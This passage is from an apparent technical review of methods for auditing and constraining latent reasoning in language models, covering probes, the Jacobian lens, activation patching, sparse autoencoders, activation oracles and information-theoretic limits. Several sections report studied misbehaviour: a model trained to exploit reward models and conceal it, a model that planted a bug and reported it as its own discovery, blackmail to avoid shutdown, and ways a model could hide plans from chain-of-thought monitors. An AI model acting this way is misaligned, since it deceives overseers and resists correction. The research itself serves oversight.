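and the entropy $H(S_t)$ of the written steps is fixed by the dataset, a lower decoding loss means that the latent thoughts demonstrably hold more about the steps. Models with lower loss also had higher accuracy, and in all of them the loss grew along the chain, so the later latent thoughts were harder to read. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is strictly bounded by the information the latent thoughts retain. That is stronger than their evidence, which is a correlation across a handful of training recipes that differ in other ways too. The measure also favours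 models trained with a decoder, since it tests almost the same skill.

Still, the results are encouraging for defenders of readable steps, because in small models doing school arithmetic, the method that made latent thoughts easiest to decode also produced the highest accuracy. It is unclear whether this extends further, and Chen and colleagues list the restriction to GPT-2 among their limitations. Both groups also needed a worked solution for every training problem. Their dataset has 385,000 examples, which earlier researchers generated with GPT-4 and reduced to equations, one per step. Arithmetic divides quite naturally into such steps, but for most other reasoning, someone would first have to decide what the steps are.

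## Reading factors out of a trained model

Factor recovery doesn't require anyone to choose the steps before training. The developer trains the model in whatever way works best, and auditors then search its hidden states for the quantities it has learned to represent. This doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, because the tools work on saved copies of its states. An auditor with the weights can examine a model that somebody else trained, and can return with a new question after an unforeseen incident. The tools apply at any layer, so she can also examine the parts of the model that a concept bottleneck leaves opaque.

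Reading factors out of a trained model works only if the network stores meaningful quantities in an orderly way. Guide Labs objected that nothing in ordinary training requires this. Defenders of the approach reply with the empirical finding that many quantities correspond to a direction in the space of hidden states, so fairly simple arithmetic can measure them.

### Probing for a known quantity

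An auditor uses a linear probe to look for one quantity that she already has in mind. Suppose she wants to know whether CODI's third latent thought records that the team has more than ten members. She runs the model on a few thousand problems, saves the third latent thought $h$ each time, and labels it 1 or 0 according to the true total. She then fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

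$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

comes close to the label. The product $w^\top h$ measures how far the state lies along the direction $w$. If the probe also does well on new problems, the state holds the information in an easily accessible form.

The probe is deliberately simple because a deep network could do the addition itself, as the decoder in SIM-CoT could. Even a linear probe can add, which is one reason to compare probes with matched controls.

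In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, a looped transformer that runs 32 rounds by default. They trained a classifier on the model's hidden states from successive rounds to predict whether its reasoning was correct. The classifier's ROC-AUC was close to 1.0 on SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) and about 0.8 on MBPP (short programming tasks). ROC-AUC is the chance that a random correct attempt scores higher than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. An auditor could use such a score to flag doubtful answers, but not to identify which step went wrong.

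### Vocabulary projection and the Jacobian lens

Vocabulary projection needs no labels, because the model's output matrix already has a direction for every token. It recovered the running totals in CODI and Coconut, and two smaller studies extend it to other designs. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, built a model whose latent thoughts are scaled sums of token vectors, so they could match each thought with the tokens nearest to it. In one GSM8K problem, seven latent thoughts read as "21/7=3" and "5*3=15", the correct calculation. In a course project on Huginn-3.5B, von Busch found that the decoded answer sometimes changed from wrong to right as the model ran more loops. One worked example and a qualitative summary are weak evidence, but they agree with the CODI results.

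The method has a known weakness. It applies the output matrix to a state from the middle of the network as if that layer arranged its information in the same way as the last one. This is roughly true near the top and fails lower down. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for it with what they call the Jacobian lens. They ask how a tiny change to the state $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, would change the final-layer states at that position and every later one. They average the answer over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix per layer, and insert it before the output matrix $W$:

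$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives ordinary vocabulary projection. A state can push the model towards a word for reasons peculiar to one context, and averaging over contexts leaves the state's general tendency to make the model say that word, now or later. The tuned lens, an older variant, also fits a matrix for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to show the answer rather than the unspoken steps before it.

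Researchers at Anthropic worked mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of their readings look very much like latent reasoning. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it completes correctly with 49. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 all rose in rank through the middle layers, then separated about 71% of the way up. 21 reached the top rank first, 42 followed about 8% of the depth later, and 49 reached it only in the last layers. In another test, they told Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The readings at a word mid-sentence included "nine" and then, in higher layers, "seven".

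The lens also produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It has one direction per token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no direction of its own.

### Swapping states between problems

Activation patching tests whether the model uses what a probe or projection has found. For example, the team problem with 3, 5 and 2 has intermediate results of 8 and 16, and a second version with 4, 5 and 2 has 9 and 18. The auditor runs the model on both problems and saves the hidden states. She then reruns the first problem, replacing its fifth latent thought with the one from the second. If that thought carries the second result and the model reads it from there, the model should now add 18 to 8 and answer 26. Neither problem has 26 as its answer, and disruption from the swap alone would be unlikely to produce it.

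The study by Cywinski and colleagues is the clearest case for latent thoughts. Their swaps, described earlier, showed that the model uses the intermediate values in the third and fifth thoughts, although a false value at the fifth did not change the answer to match very often. They ran these tests on a model whose latent thoughts do contribute something. They had trained one Llama 3.2 1B model to answer in three modes, so that the comparison would not depend on differences in training:

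| Test set | Direct answer | Latent thoughts | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.7 | 41.6 | 42.1 |
| MultiArith | 67.8 | 83.3 | 80.4 |
| SVAMP | 45.8 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2 | 66.9 | 64.8 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. Latent thoughts improve accuracy about as much as written steps do in arithmetic, but not at all on common-sense questions. The model can already solve many of the arithmetic problems without latent thoughts, however, which limits the effect any swap could have. Putting random vectors in the last two latent positions did not reduce accuracy, which suggests that the model did no further useful computation after it had the second intermediate value.

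The study was a short research sprint on one small model. Its templates all had two intermediate steps, so the researchers knew how many values to look for, but an auditor with an unfamiliar problem would not.

### Mapping latent thoughts onto written steps

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, went after whole steps instead of single numbers, and used larger models. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with six latent thoughts. For 1,000 GSM8K problems, they collected the latent thoughts and also the hidden state $c_t$ that the model holds at the end of written step $t$. They averaged the latent thoughts that seemed to belong to that step into one vector $\bar{z}_t$ and fitted a linear map $f$ to minimise

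$$1 - \cos\big(f(\bar{z}_t),\, c_t\big)$$

The cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.61 higher with the map than without it. In a separate test, vocabulary projection of $\bar{z}_t$ gave a top token that matched the written step 38% of the time.

The map produces a hidden state that someone would still have to turn into words, although Chang and colleagues describe the result as reconstructing the textual steps. The map may also be overfitted. For an 8B model it has nearly 17 million weights, fitted to perhaps a few thousand steps from 1,000 problems, so it could match those steps closely without having learned a general relation. The paper mentions no held-out problems for this test.

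They then used the map to steer the model. While it was working, they averaged its last two latent thoughts, moved the average part of the way towards the state that the map assigned to it, and let the model answer. On GSM8K, accuracy for Qwen3-8B rose from 50.4% to 51.9% with Coconut and from 62.1% to 63.5% with CODI. They also tried four other ways of adjusting latent thoughts. Across all five methods, three models and four test sets, every reported change was a gain, of between 0.4 and 1.8 points. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, 1.5 points is about 20 problems. Luck alone can't easily explain such consistent gains, but they don't show that the map had identified the steps correctly, because the paper reports no comparison with an equally large push in a random direction.

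Their other interventions make the latent thoughts look less important than the paper's summary suggests. Removing all six changed only 10.7% of answers. Transplanting a whole latent sequence from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas transplanting written steps changed 95%. The question stayed in view throughout, as in the CODI study, so these larger models may have solved most of the problems from the question alone. A targeted edit to one early thought did more, changing 21.5% to 24.1% of answers depending on the method. This proves that a well-chosen edit can influence the answer, but not that the unedited thought was doing much. (One of the two methods moves the thought in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely, and an auditor would not usually have the correct answer.)

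### Unspoken steps in larger models

In ordinary models there are no separate latent thoughts to swap, and a hidden state may hold many things that the auditor wants to leave alone. Gurnee and colleagues therefore exchange two concepts inside the state. They complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with Sonnet 4.5, which answers 8. The word "spider" appears nowhere in the text but ranks high in the Jacobian lens. Let the columns of $V$ be the lens directions for "spider" and "ant". The coordinates of the state along these directions are $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $c'$ is the same pair in reverse order. The patched state is

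$$h' = h + V(c' - c)$$

Everything in $h$ at right angles to the two directions stays as it was. After the swap, the model's top answer was 6.

They repeated this with 50 prompts that require one unspoken fact, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement ranked first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping spider for ant took effect earlier than swapping 8 for 6, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number. If the swap worked only because the "spider" direction already contained a little "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

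A further experiment tested how much of a state an auditor has to be able to read. The researchers built a probe for each unspoken fact without using the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the fact in different ways. They then split each probe into a part that a few lens directions can express and a remainder. The readable part usually accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. Swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts, against 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also held the readable part fixed, so that later layers could not rebuild it, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. For this type of question, the readable part therefore carried most of the causal effect.

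Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the global workspace of neuroscience, a theory in which the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many processes at once. The comparison is less exact than the experimental results, and auditors don't need it. They need to know which computations go through the readable part, and the same paper shows that some don't. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its hidden states. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another task, the model had to break lines at a consistent width, which requires some record of how many characters it has written, but no number appeared in the lens.

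The method works poorly on numbers more generally. In a test with 16 functions, such as the capital of a country or the month after a given one, swaps made the correct new answer rank first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps worked well for countries but badly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers elsewhere or stores them along directions that don't match the number tokens. This is a fairly serious gap for anyone auditing arithmetic.

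Outsiders cannot rerun the Claude experiments because Anthropic does not release the weights. But the method works on other models, and *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open one.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the auditor must name the quantity first, and with a lens she can see only what has a token. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to find the factors by itself. It consists of an encoder, which turns a hidden state $h$ into a long list of strengths $f$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder, which adds up the matching directions from a dictionary $D$:

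$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = D f, \qquad L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Many versions also add a constant to $\hat{h}$. The first part of the loss $L$ penalises the difference between the state and its reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength, which favours reconstructing each state from few directions. The developer chooses $\lambda$ to set the balance between the two parts. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the state has numbers.

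In a small example with invented values, the state is $h = (3.0,\ 4.1)$, the dictionary has the three directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The first two directions, at strengths 3.0 and 4.1, rebuild the state perfectly, with a loss of $0 + 0.1 \times 7.1 = 0.71$. The third direction alone, at strength 5, gives $(3.0,\ 4.0)$, which is slightly off, but the loss is only $0.01 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.51$, so training favours it. The third direction fits best at strength 5.08, but the loss is lowest at 5.03 because the penalty reduces every strength a little. And if the state held two separate things, the autoencoder has merged them into one because doing so lowers the loss.

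After training, a person or a language model looks at the texts in which a direction is strongest and gives it a name. An auditor can then list the named directions active in any state, or remove one and see what changes. The list depends on the dictionary, and another training run may produce a different dictionary.

Benchmark results for sparse autoencoders were disappointing in 2025. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 113 classification datasets, using either the model's hidden states or the activations of autoencoder features. The autoencoders gave no consistent advantage, even in conditions that should favour them, such as scarce data and noisy labels. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues tested how well different methods could detect a given concept in Gemma 2 models and steer the text towards it. Subtracting the average hidden state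 without the concept from the average with it detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, and prompting was better for steering.

These results do not rule out the use of autoencoders that defenders care most about, which is helping an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for. Both benchmarks specify the concept in advance and supply examples that can be used to fit a probe.

### Models that answer questions about hidden states

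An activation oracle goes further in the same direction by letting the auditor ask in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study and train it to take hidden states as part of its prompt. The prompt gives a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the copy's second layer, they add one saved state $v_i$ to its own state $h_i$ at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

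$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \, \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The copy then answers as a chatbot would. It trains on three tasks: answering questions about the instructions that a model is following, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words before or after a stretch of text from that stretch's states. The last task can use any text, so it supplies unlimited data.

The researchers tested whether the oracle could recover information that appears nowhere in the prompt. They took 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, and asked the oracle for the word. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that examines the model's internals. On a version of Llama 3.3 70B that follows a coded instruction and conceals it, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier tool 52%. Methods that only use prompts, such as starting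 a sentence with "The secret is" and letting the model finish, beat the oracle on one of three such tasks.

An oracle may also score well by reconstructing the surrounding text from a hidden state and then answering from that text, as any reader could. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave them prompts containing only a name. The oracles for open models got about 14% of the facts right, compared with 5% for copies without the training, and Claude Haiku 3.5's oracle got 35%. So the oracles extract some information that isn't in the text, though not much. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still treats text reconstruction as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and proposes richer conversations, states from several layers and a stronger injected signal as partial remedies.

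The oracle's answer also doesn't show which part of the state produced it, and Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrongly and seldom express doubt. An auditor would have to confirm anything important by patching or another method. Natural language autoencoders have a built-in check because they rebuild the state from its description. None of these tests involved a model that reasons in latent thoughts.

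### Finding a hidden objective

In the exercises so far, the researchers know the correct answer and can look for it, but in a blind audit the investigators don't know what is wrong with the model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind audit of a language model they had trained to exploit errors in reward models (the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training) and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams that investigated the model had its weights and training data. All three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not find it.

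This is good evidence that access matters. It is weaker evidence about factor recovery in particular, because the successful teams had the data as well as the weights, and four teams are too few to separate the effects of the data from those of the weights.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a model with similar training and found "reward" and "bias" among the readings on ordinary prompts. In a model disposed to write malicious code, they found "secretly" and "trick". This was an easier test than the blind one because they knew what each model had learned. Their cases from Anthropic's regular safety checks are closer to what an auditor would meet. In one, a model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens gave "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" on the word "add", before the model wrote any word about deception.

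In one case they also tested whether a reading affected the model's behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and in 71% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the lens directions for such words, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, up from none. An auditor who watched only the unmodified model would have missed this. But the model still refused in most of the altered runs, usually because blackmail is wrong, so its recognition of the test explains only part of its good behaviour.

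### Computing time, lost detail and human work

Some of these tools take little compute to train. A probe has one weight for each number in the state. The Jacobian lens needs 1,000 prompts and a good deal of computing to trace the effect of each layer. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle for Qwen3-8B in 10 hours on an H100 graphics processor, and their oracle for Llama 3.3 70B in 90 hours on the newer H200. An oracle for a base model also works on fine-tuned versions of it without retraining, which helps a company that audits many variants. Sparse autoencoders take much more compute for large models, because a useful dictionary can contain millions of directions.

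These dictionaries also lose information. In 2024 OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million directions on GPT-4, then ran the model on the reconstructed states. It predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power, so an auditor who reads only the dictionary misses information that was evidently useful to GPT-4. The Jacobian lens leaves out more, since its readable part never explained more than 10% of the variation in Claude's hidden states. The rest seems to include a lot of information for keeping track of grammar, but nobody has gone through it all.

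People still do much of the work. The CODI study relied on 20 templates written by someone who knew which values to expect. For the blackmail experiment, the researchers went through the top readings and picked out 28 tokens that could only mean the model had recognised a test. They would need a new list for a different scenario.

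## Limiting what passes between readable steps

Factor recovery leaves part of a model's latent states unexplained, because each tool can find only the kinds of factors it can represent. A developer can instead leave most of these states unread and restrict what the model can do with them. One limit is on width, the amount of information that one part of a computation can pass to the next. Another is on depth, the number of steps the model can take in a row before it has to write something a person can read.

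The best argument for these limits is that they cover reasoning nobody thought to look for. A limit on width or depth applies to every computation the architecture allows, including plans no auditor has imagined, whereas a probe for running totals finds only running totals and a concept bottleneck has only the slots somebody chose for it. The limits also don't require anyone to label concepts or write worked solutions. A developer can work out the limit from the design before paying for training, while the design is still cheap to change.

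### Measuring information in bits

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For a signal $X$ and a message $T$ about it, mutual information is the number of bits that the message gives about the signal, on average:

$$I(X;T) = \sum_{x,t} p(x,t)\,\log_2 \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)} = H(X) - H(X \mid T)$$

$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the signal before the message arrives, and $H(X \mid T)$ is the uncertainty that remains after it. Suppose the total after the first round of the team problem is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 16, so $H(X)$ is 4 bits. A message that reveals only whether the total is above 8 leaves eight possibilities, so $H(X \mid T)$ is 3 bits and the mutual information between the message and the total is 1 bit.

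The data-processing inequality is the rule that later processing cannot add information about the original signal. If a quantity $Y$ is related to $X$, and $T$ depends on $X$ alone, then $I(Y;T) \le I(Y;X)$. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, uses this rule to explain why compression involves a trade-off: whatever a compressed message leaves out about $Y$ is gone for good. The same rule limits an output $\hat{y}$ that the model computes from the message and nothing else. If there are $K$ possible messages,

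$$I(X;\hat{y}) \le I(X;T) \le \log_2 K$$

With a one-bit message, the answer can reflect at most one bit of the first-round total, however large the network that reads the message. A strict concept bottleneck obeys the same inequality, but here the bound depends only on the number of possible messages, not on labels. The guarantee fails if information can reach the answer by a second route. The CODI and Coconut models can read the question throughout, so narrowing the latent thoughts alone would not limit what the answer can reflect.

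### The information bottleneck

A developer who narrows a channel has to decide what should still get through. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from speech. A transcript contains far less information than the sound, by orders of magnitude, so a listener who wants the words can discard almost everything else. A listener who wants to identify the speaker would have to keep different things. They therefore define the relevant information in $X$ by means of a second variable $Y$, and choose the message that minimises

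$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

The first term charges for every bit the message keeps about the input, and the second gives credit for the bits that help to predict $Y$. At $\beta = 0$ the best policy is to send the same message every time. As $\beta$ grows, the message becomes as detailed as the input. In between, the solution has the form

$$p(t \mid x) \propto p(t)\, \exp\!\big(-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}[\,p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid t)\,]\big)$$

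where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one prediction of $Y$ lies from another. Inputs that lead to the same prediction tend to share a message.

If $Y$ is the final answer, the objective removes the reasoning needed for an audit, because it keeps only what helps predict the answer. The ideal message is the same for any two team problems that both come to 24, whatever their numbers. It contains the 24 but not the 8 or the 16. A developer could make $Y$ the written steps instead, but then somebody has to supply the steps.

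For a long time the method was hard to apply to neural networks, because mutual information is hard to compute outside a few simple cases. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both terms with bounds that a network can train on. Their encoder turns each input into a cloud of possible vectors, a Gaussian with a mean and a spread, and passes on one vector $z$ drawn from it. A wide cloud blurs the message. The loss over $N$ examples is

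$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[-\log q(y_n \mid z)\big] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(z \mid x_n)\,\|\,r(z)\,\big] \Big)$$

Here $q$ is a second network that predicts the output from $z$. Its error bounds $I(Z;Y)$ from below, apart from a constant. The distribution $r$ is a fixed reference cloud, and the average distance from it bounds $I(Z;X)$ from above. (The $\beta$ now multiplies the cost of information, so a large $\beta$ means strong compression, the reverse of the convention in Tishby and colleagues.)

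On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method misclassified 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. It did best when the channel carried roughly 10 to 100 bits about each 784-pixel image. When $\beta$ rose above about 0.01, the channel carried less than the $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits needed to identify one of ten digits, and the error rose sharply, as expected.

However, the limit applies only to the average number of bits per input. A model could send 2 bits about nearly every input and several hundred about a rare one, and the average would hardly change. An auditor who worries about rare misbehaviour needs a channel with a fixed maximum for every input.

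### Discrete codebooks

A codebook provides that ceiling. In the design of van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, the network holds a list of $K$ learned vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$. It compares each encoder output $z_e$ with the list and replaces it with the nearest entry:

$$z_q = e_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_j \|z_e - e_j\|$$

Suppose the codebook has the four entries $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the encoder produces $(0.9,\ 0.2)$. The nearest entry is $(1,0)$, so later layers receive $(1,0)$. The differences of 0.1 and 0.2 are discarded and can't carry a hidden message. Identifying one of $K$ entries takes $\log_2 K$ bits (*Rate-Adaptive Quantization*, 2024), so a choice among four entries can carry up to 2 bits, and a choice among 512 can carry up to 9.

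Training needs a workaround. A tiny change to $z_e$ usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so there is no useful slope for the training to follow. Van den Oord and colleagues copy the error signal from the chosen entry straight back to the encoder, as if the replacement had not happened. As a quantity to minimise, their loss is

$$L = -\log p(x \mid z_q) + \|\text{sg}[z_e] - e_k\|^2 + \beta\,\|z_e - \text{sg}[e_k]\|^2$$

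where $\text{sg}$ marks a value that training treats as fixed. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of the input. The second moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output, and the third stops the encoder's output from wandering away from its entry.

Very little information was enough for some purposes. The model compressed colour images of 393,216 bits into 1,024 codes of 9 bits each, or 9,216 bits, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier. For frames from a simulated maze, three codes, or 27 bits per picture, were enough to recover much of the room's layout and the nearby walls. On recorded speech, the codes preserved the words but changed the intonation, although the model had no information about language except the sound.

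They also tried a softer version that starts with approximate rounding and tightens it during training. When they trained it from scratch, it failed because the decoder always learned to undo the approximate rounding, so the information was never really compressed. This is a useful warning for anyone who wants to constrain a model's hidden reasoning, since the model will learn to pass extra information through a channel that is only nominally narrow.

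Hard codebooks can be difficult to train. Łańcucki and Khurana (2020), in *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models*, found that learning suffers when the codebook entries are poorly initialized and when the encoder's outputs keep shifting while the entries are still adjusting to them. Raising the codebook's learning rate and periodically resetting entries to match the data both helped.

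### One token and one hidden state

A language model's vocabulary is a codebook too. The figure of about 15 bits per token that Zhu and colleagues give corresponds to a vocabulary of $2^{15}$, or 32,768, tokens. Gemma 3 chooses among 262,144, which makes 18 bits. On the other side of their comparison is a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each:

$$2{,}560 \times 16 = 40{,}960 \text{ bits}, \qquad \frac{40{,}960}{15} \approx 2{,}731$$

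One latent thought of this size has the same capacity as about 2,731 tokens, or several pages of text. Six such thoughts, the number CODI uses, have the same capacity as more than 16,000 tokens.

In practice, neither channel comes close to its capacity. A token that a reader could have guessed with probability one half carries 1 bit of information rather than the full 15. A hidden state also carries less than its capacity, because it must tolerate small errors and many of its numbers are correlated. The maze pictures, which remained usable at 27 bits, also show that useful content can be much smaller than capacity.

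Information passes from one word to the next through the stored states of earlier positions, which attention reads, as well as through the token. Sheffield and colleagues encounter this problem when they consider defining a readable step by its bits alone. A model could store thousands of bits for later passes to retrieve with almost no computation, but a sensible rule can't forbid such storage because it is a standard way to save computing time. One remedy they suggest is to cap the number of bits that pass through the bottlenecks at a fixed fraction of the number of computing operations.

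### Small channels that nobody can read

In a codebook with 512 entries, entry 317 means whatever the encoder and decoder learned to use it for. Training rewards them for using it consistently with each other, whether or not that use matches a concept people would recognize. Speech codes were found to preserve words once the model was trained, but the design did not guarantee this.

Language models can reason in such codes. In abstract chain of thought, which Ramji and colleagues proposed in 2026, a model learns to use extra tokens that have no set relation to human language. It might solve the team problem by writing extra token 41, then extra token 7, then "24". Each extra token carries about as few bits as a word, but a reader learns nothing from it.

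A narrow channel has few enough possible messages for an auditor to test them all. With a 9-bit channel, she can try all 512 messages and record what the rest of the model does with each one. Even 27 bits allow only about 134 million messages, which a computer could work through for a small decoder. Nobody could do this for 40,960 bits. Testing each code separately is less helpful when the model sends a sequence of codes, because the meaning of one may depend on those before it, and ten 9-bit codes already allow $2^{90}$ combinations.

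Tightening the channel could even make text less readable. Ordinary language repeats itself and uses many words to say little, and this redundancy helps readers notice when something doesn't fit. A model that must pack more into each token has a reason to drop that redundancy. Sheffield and colleagues mention a similar argument, that a restricted channel encourages a model to hide information in its wording, and say they don't know whether it outweighs the arguments on the other side.

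They still see some merit in a rule based only on bits, because an auditor could apply it without judging how the developer trained the model. The rule would treat abstract chain of thought as no worse than English, but it would flag Coconut. They think latent thoughts like Coconut's may become competitive at a smaller training scale than abstract codes. If so, the rule would cover the design that companies are more likely to use.

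### Why long reasoning has to surface

The case for limiting depth starts from the fact that a transformer can return a result from its top layer to its bottom layer only by writing a token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, bases a safety argument on this fact. The most severe harms, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer undetected, probably require planning, and planning requires working memory to hold intermediate results and build on them. When a chain of steps is too long for one pass, the model can extend its working memory only by writing text. A model that plans at length must therefore write down part of its plan, even if it would not otherwise explain its reasoning.

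They conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand what it contains. The transformer architecture establishes only the first claim, since a model could in principle give its words entirely private meanings and the text would still work as memory. The second claim depends on training, because models learn from human writing and tend to keep using words as people do.

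Korbak and colleagues note limits to what this property implies. Only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, so a model might write out the harmless part of a plan while the incriminating part stays in the layers. Some dangerous acts may need hardly any reasoning, especially once people routinely trust models with high-stakes work. As models learn to do more in a single pass, fewer tasks will be difficult enough to require written reasoning. On easier tasks, a model may still write its thoughts down out of habit.

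"Sufficiently difficult" is also vague. To judge a new design, a developer needs to know how long a calculation can run between readable steps. Counting layers is a poor measure of this because it isn't clear whether a normalisation step is a separate layer, or whether an attention block should count the same as a single matrix multiplication.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a measure from circuit theory, where the elementary operations of a calculation are called gates. They allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a function made of smooth pieces to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path. This is roughly how long the calculation would take if every gate had its own processor, so depth measures the part of the work that parallel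 computing cannot shorten.

Different circuits can compute the same function, so they define the depth of a network $f_\theta$ by the shallowest:

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f_\theta$, and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. Circuit size must be at most polynomial in the number of weights. Otherwise, one could replace any network with a table of all its inputs and outputs, which is shallow but too large to ever exist.

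For a model that runs many times in a row, all the runs are joined into one large circuit, and certain nodes are marked as interpretable, meaning that a person can understand what they hold. The model's inputs and outputs always count as interpretable, and in an ordinary language model, so does each written token. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between an interpretable node and the interpretable nodes that feed it.

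Finding the shallowest circuit is usually hopeless, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. The algorithm for such a bound starts at an interpretable node and works backwards:

1. Charge 1 for an operation on one or two numbers, and $\log_2 n$, rounded up, for combining $n$ numbers.
2. Add the largest total among the operations that feed this one.
3. Stop at any interpretable node.
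4. Repeat from every interpretable node and keep the largest result.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a ReLU, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies (1), adds the four products in pairs (2) and applies a ReLU (1), for 4 more. The output multiplies (1) and adds the four products in pairs (2), for 3 more. The total depth is $2 + 4 + 3 = 9$.

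This example also shows how loose an upper bound can be. The network maps one number to one number and its graph is made of straight pieces, so the whole network counts as a single gate of the second kind, and its true depth under the definition is 1. Large language models have no such obvious shortcut, but nobody can rule out shallower circuits for them. A bound of 9 therefore does not prove that a model performs nine steps of reasoning.

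For the Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out the bounds by hand and then wrote a program that does it in seconds. $T$ is the length of the text in tokens, and the last two columns give the depth at the longest text each model accepts:

| Model | Layers | Formula by hand | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 | 5,728 |
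| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6{,}036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8{,}482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 | 14,856 |

In the smallest model, 22 layers look back over at most 512 tokens and have a depth of 169 each. The other four attend to the whole text and have a depth of 181 each. The operations before and after the layers add 48. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the total. The program's figures are 27% to 29% higher because it misses some ways of merging operations.

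The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many weights per token, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably reduce depth. But they used a model with only 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, and much of the difference comes from the model having fewer layers than Gemma.

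### How depth grows in different designs

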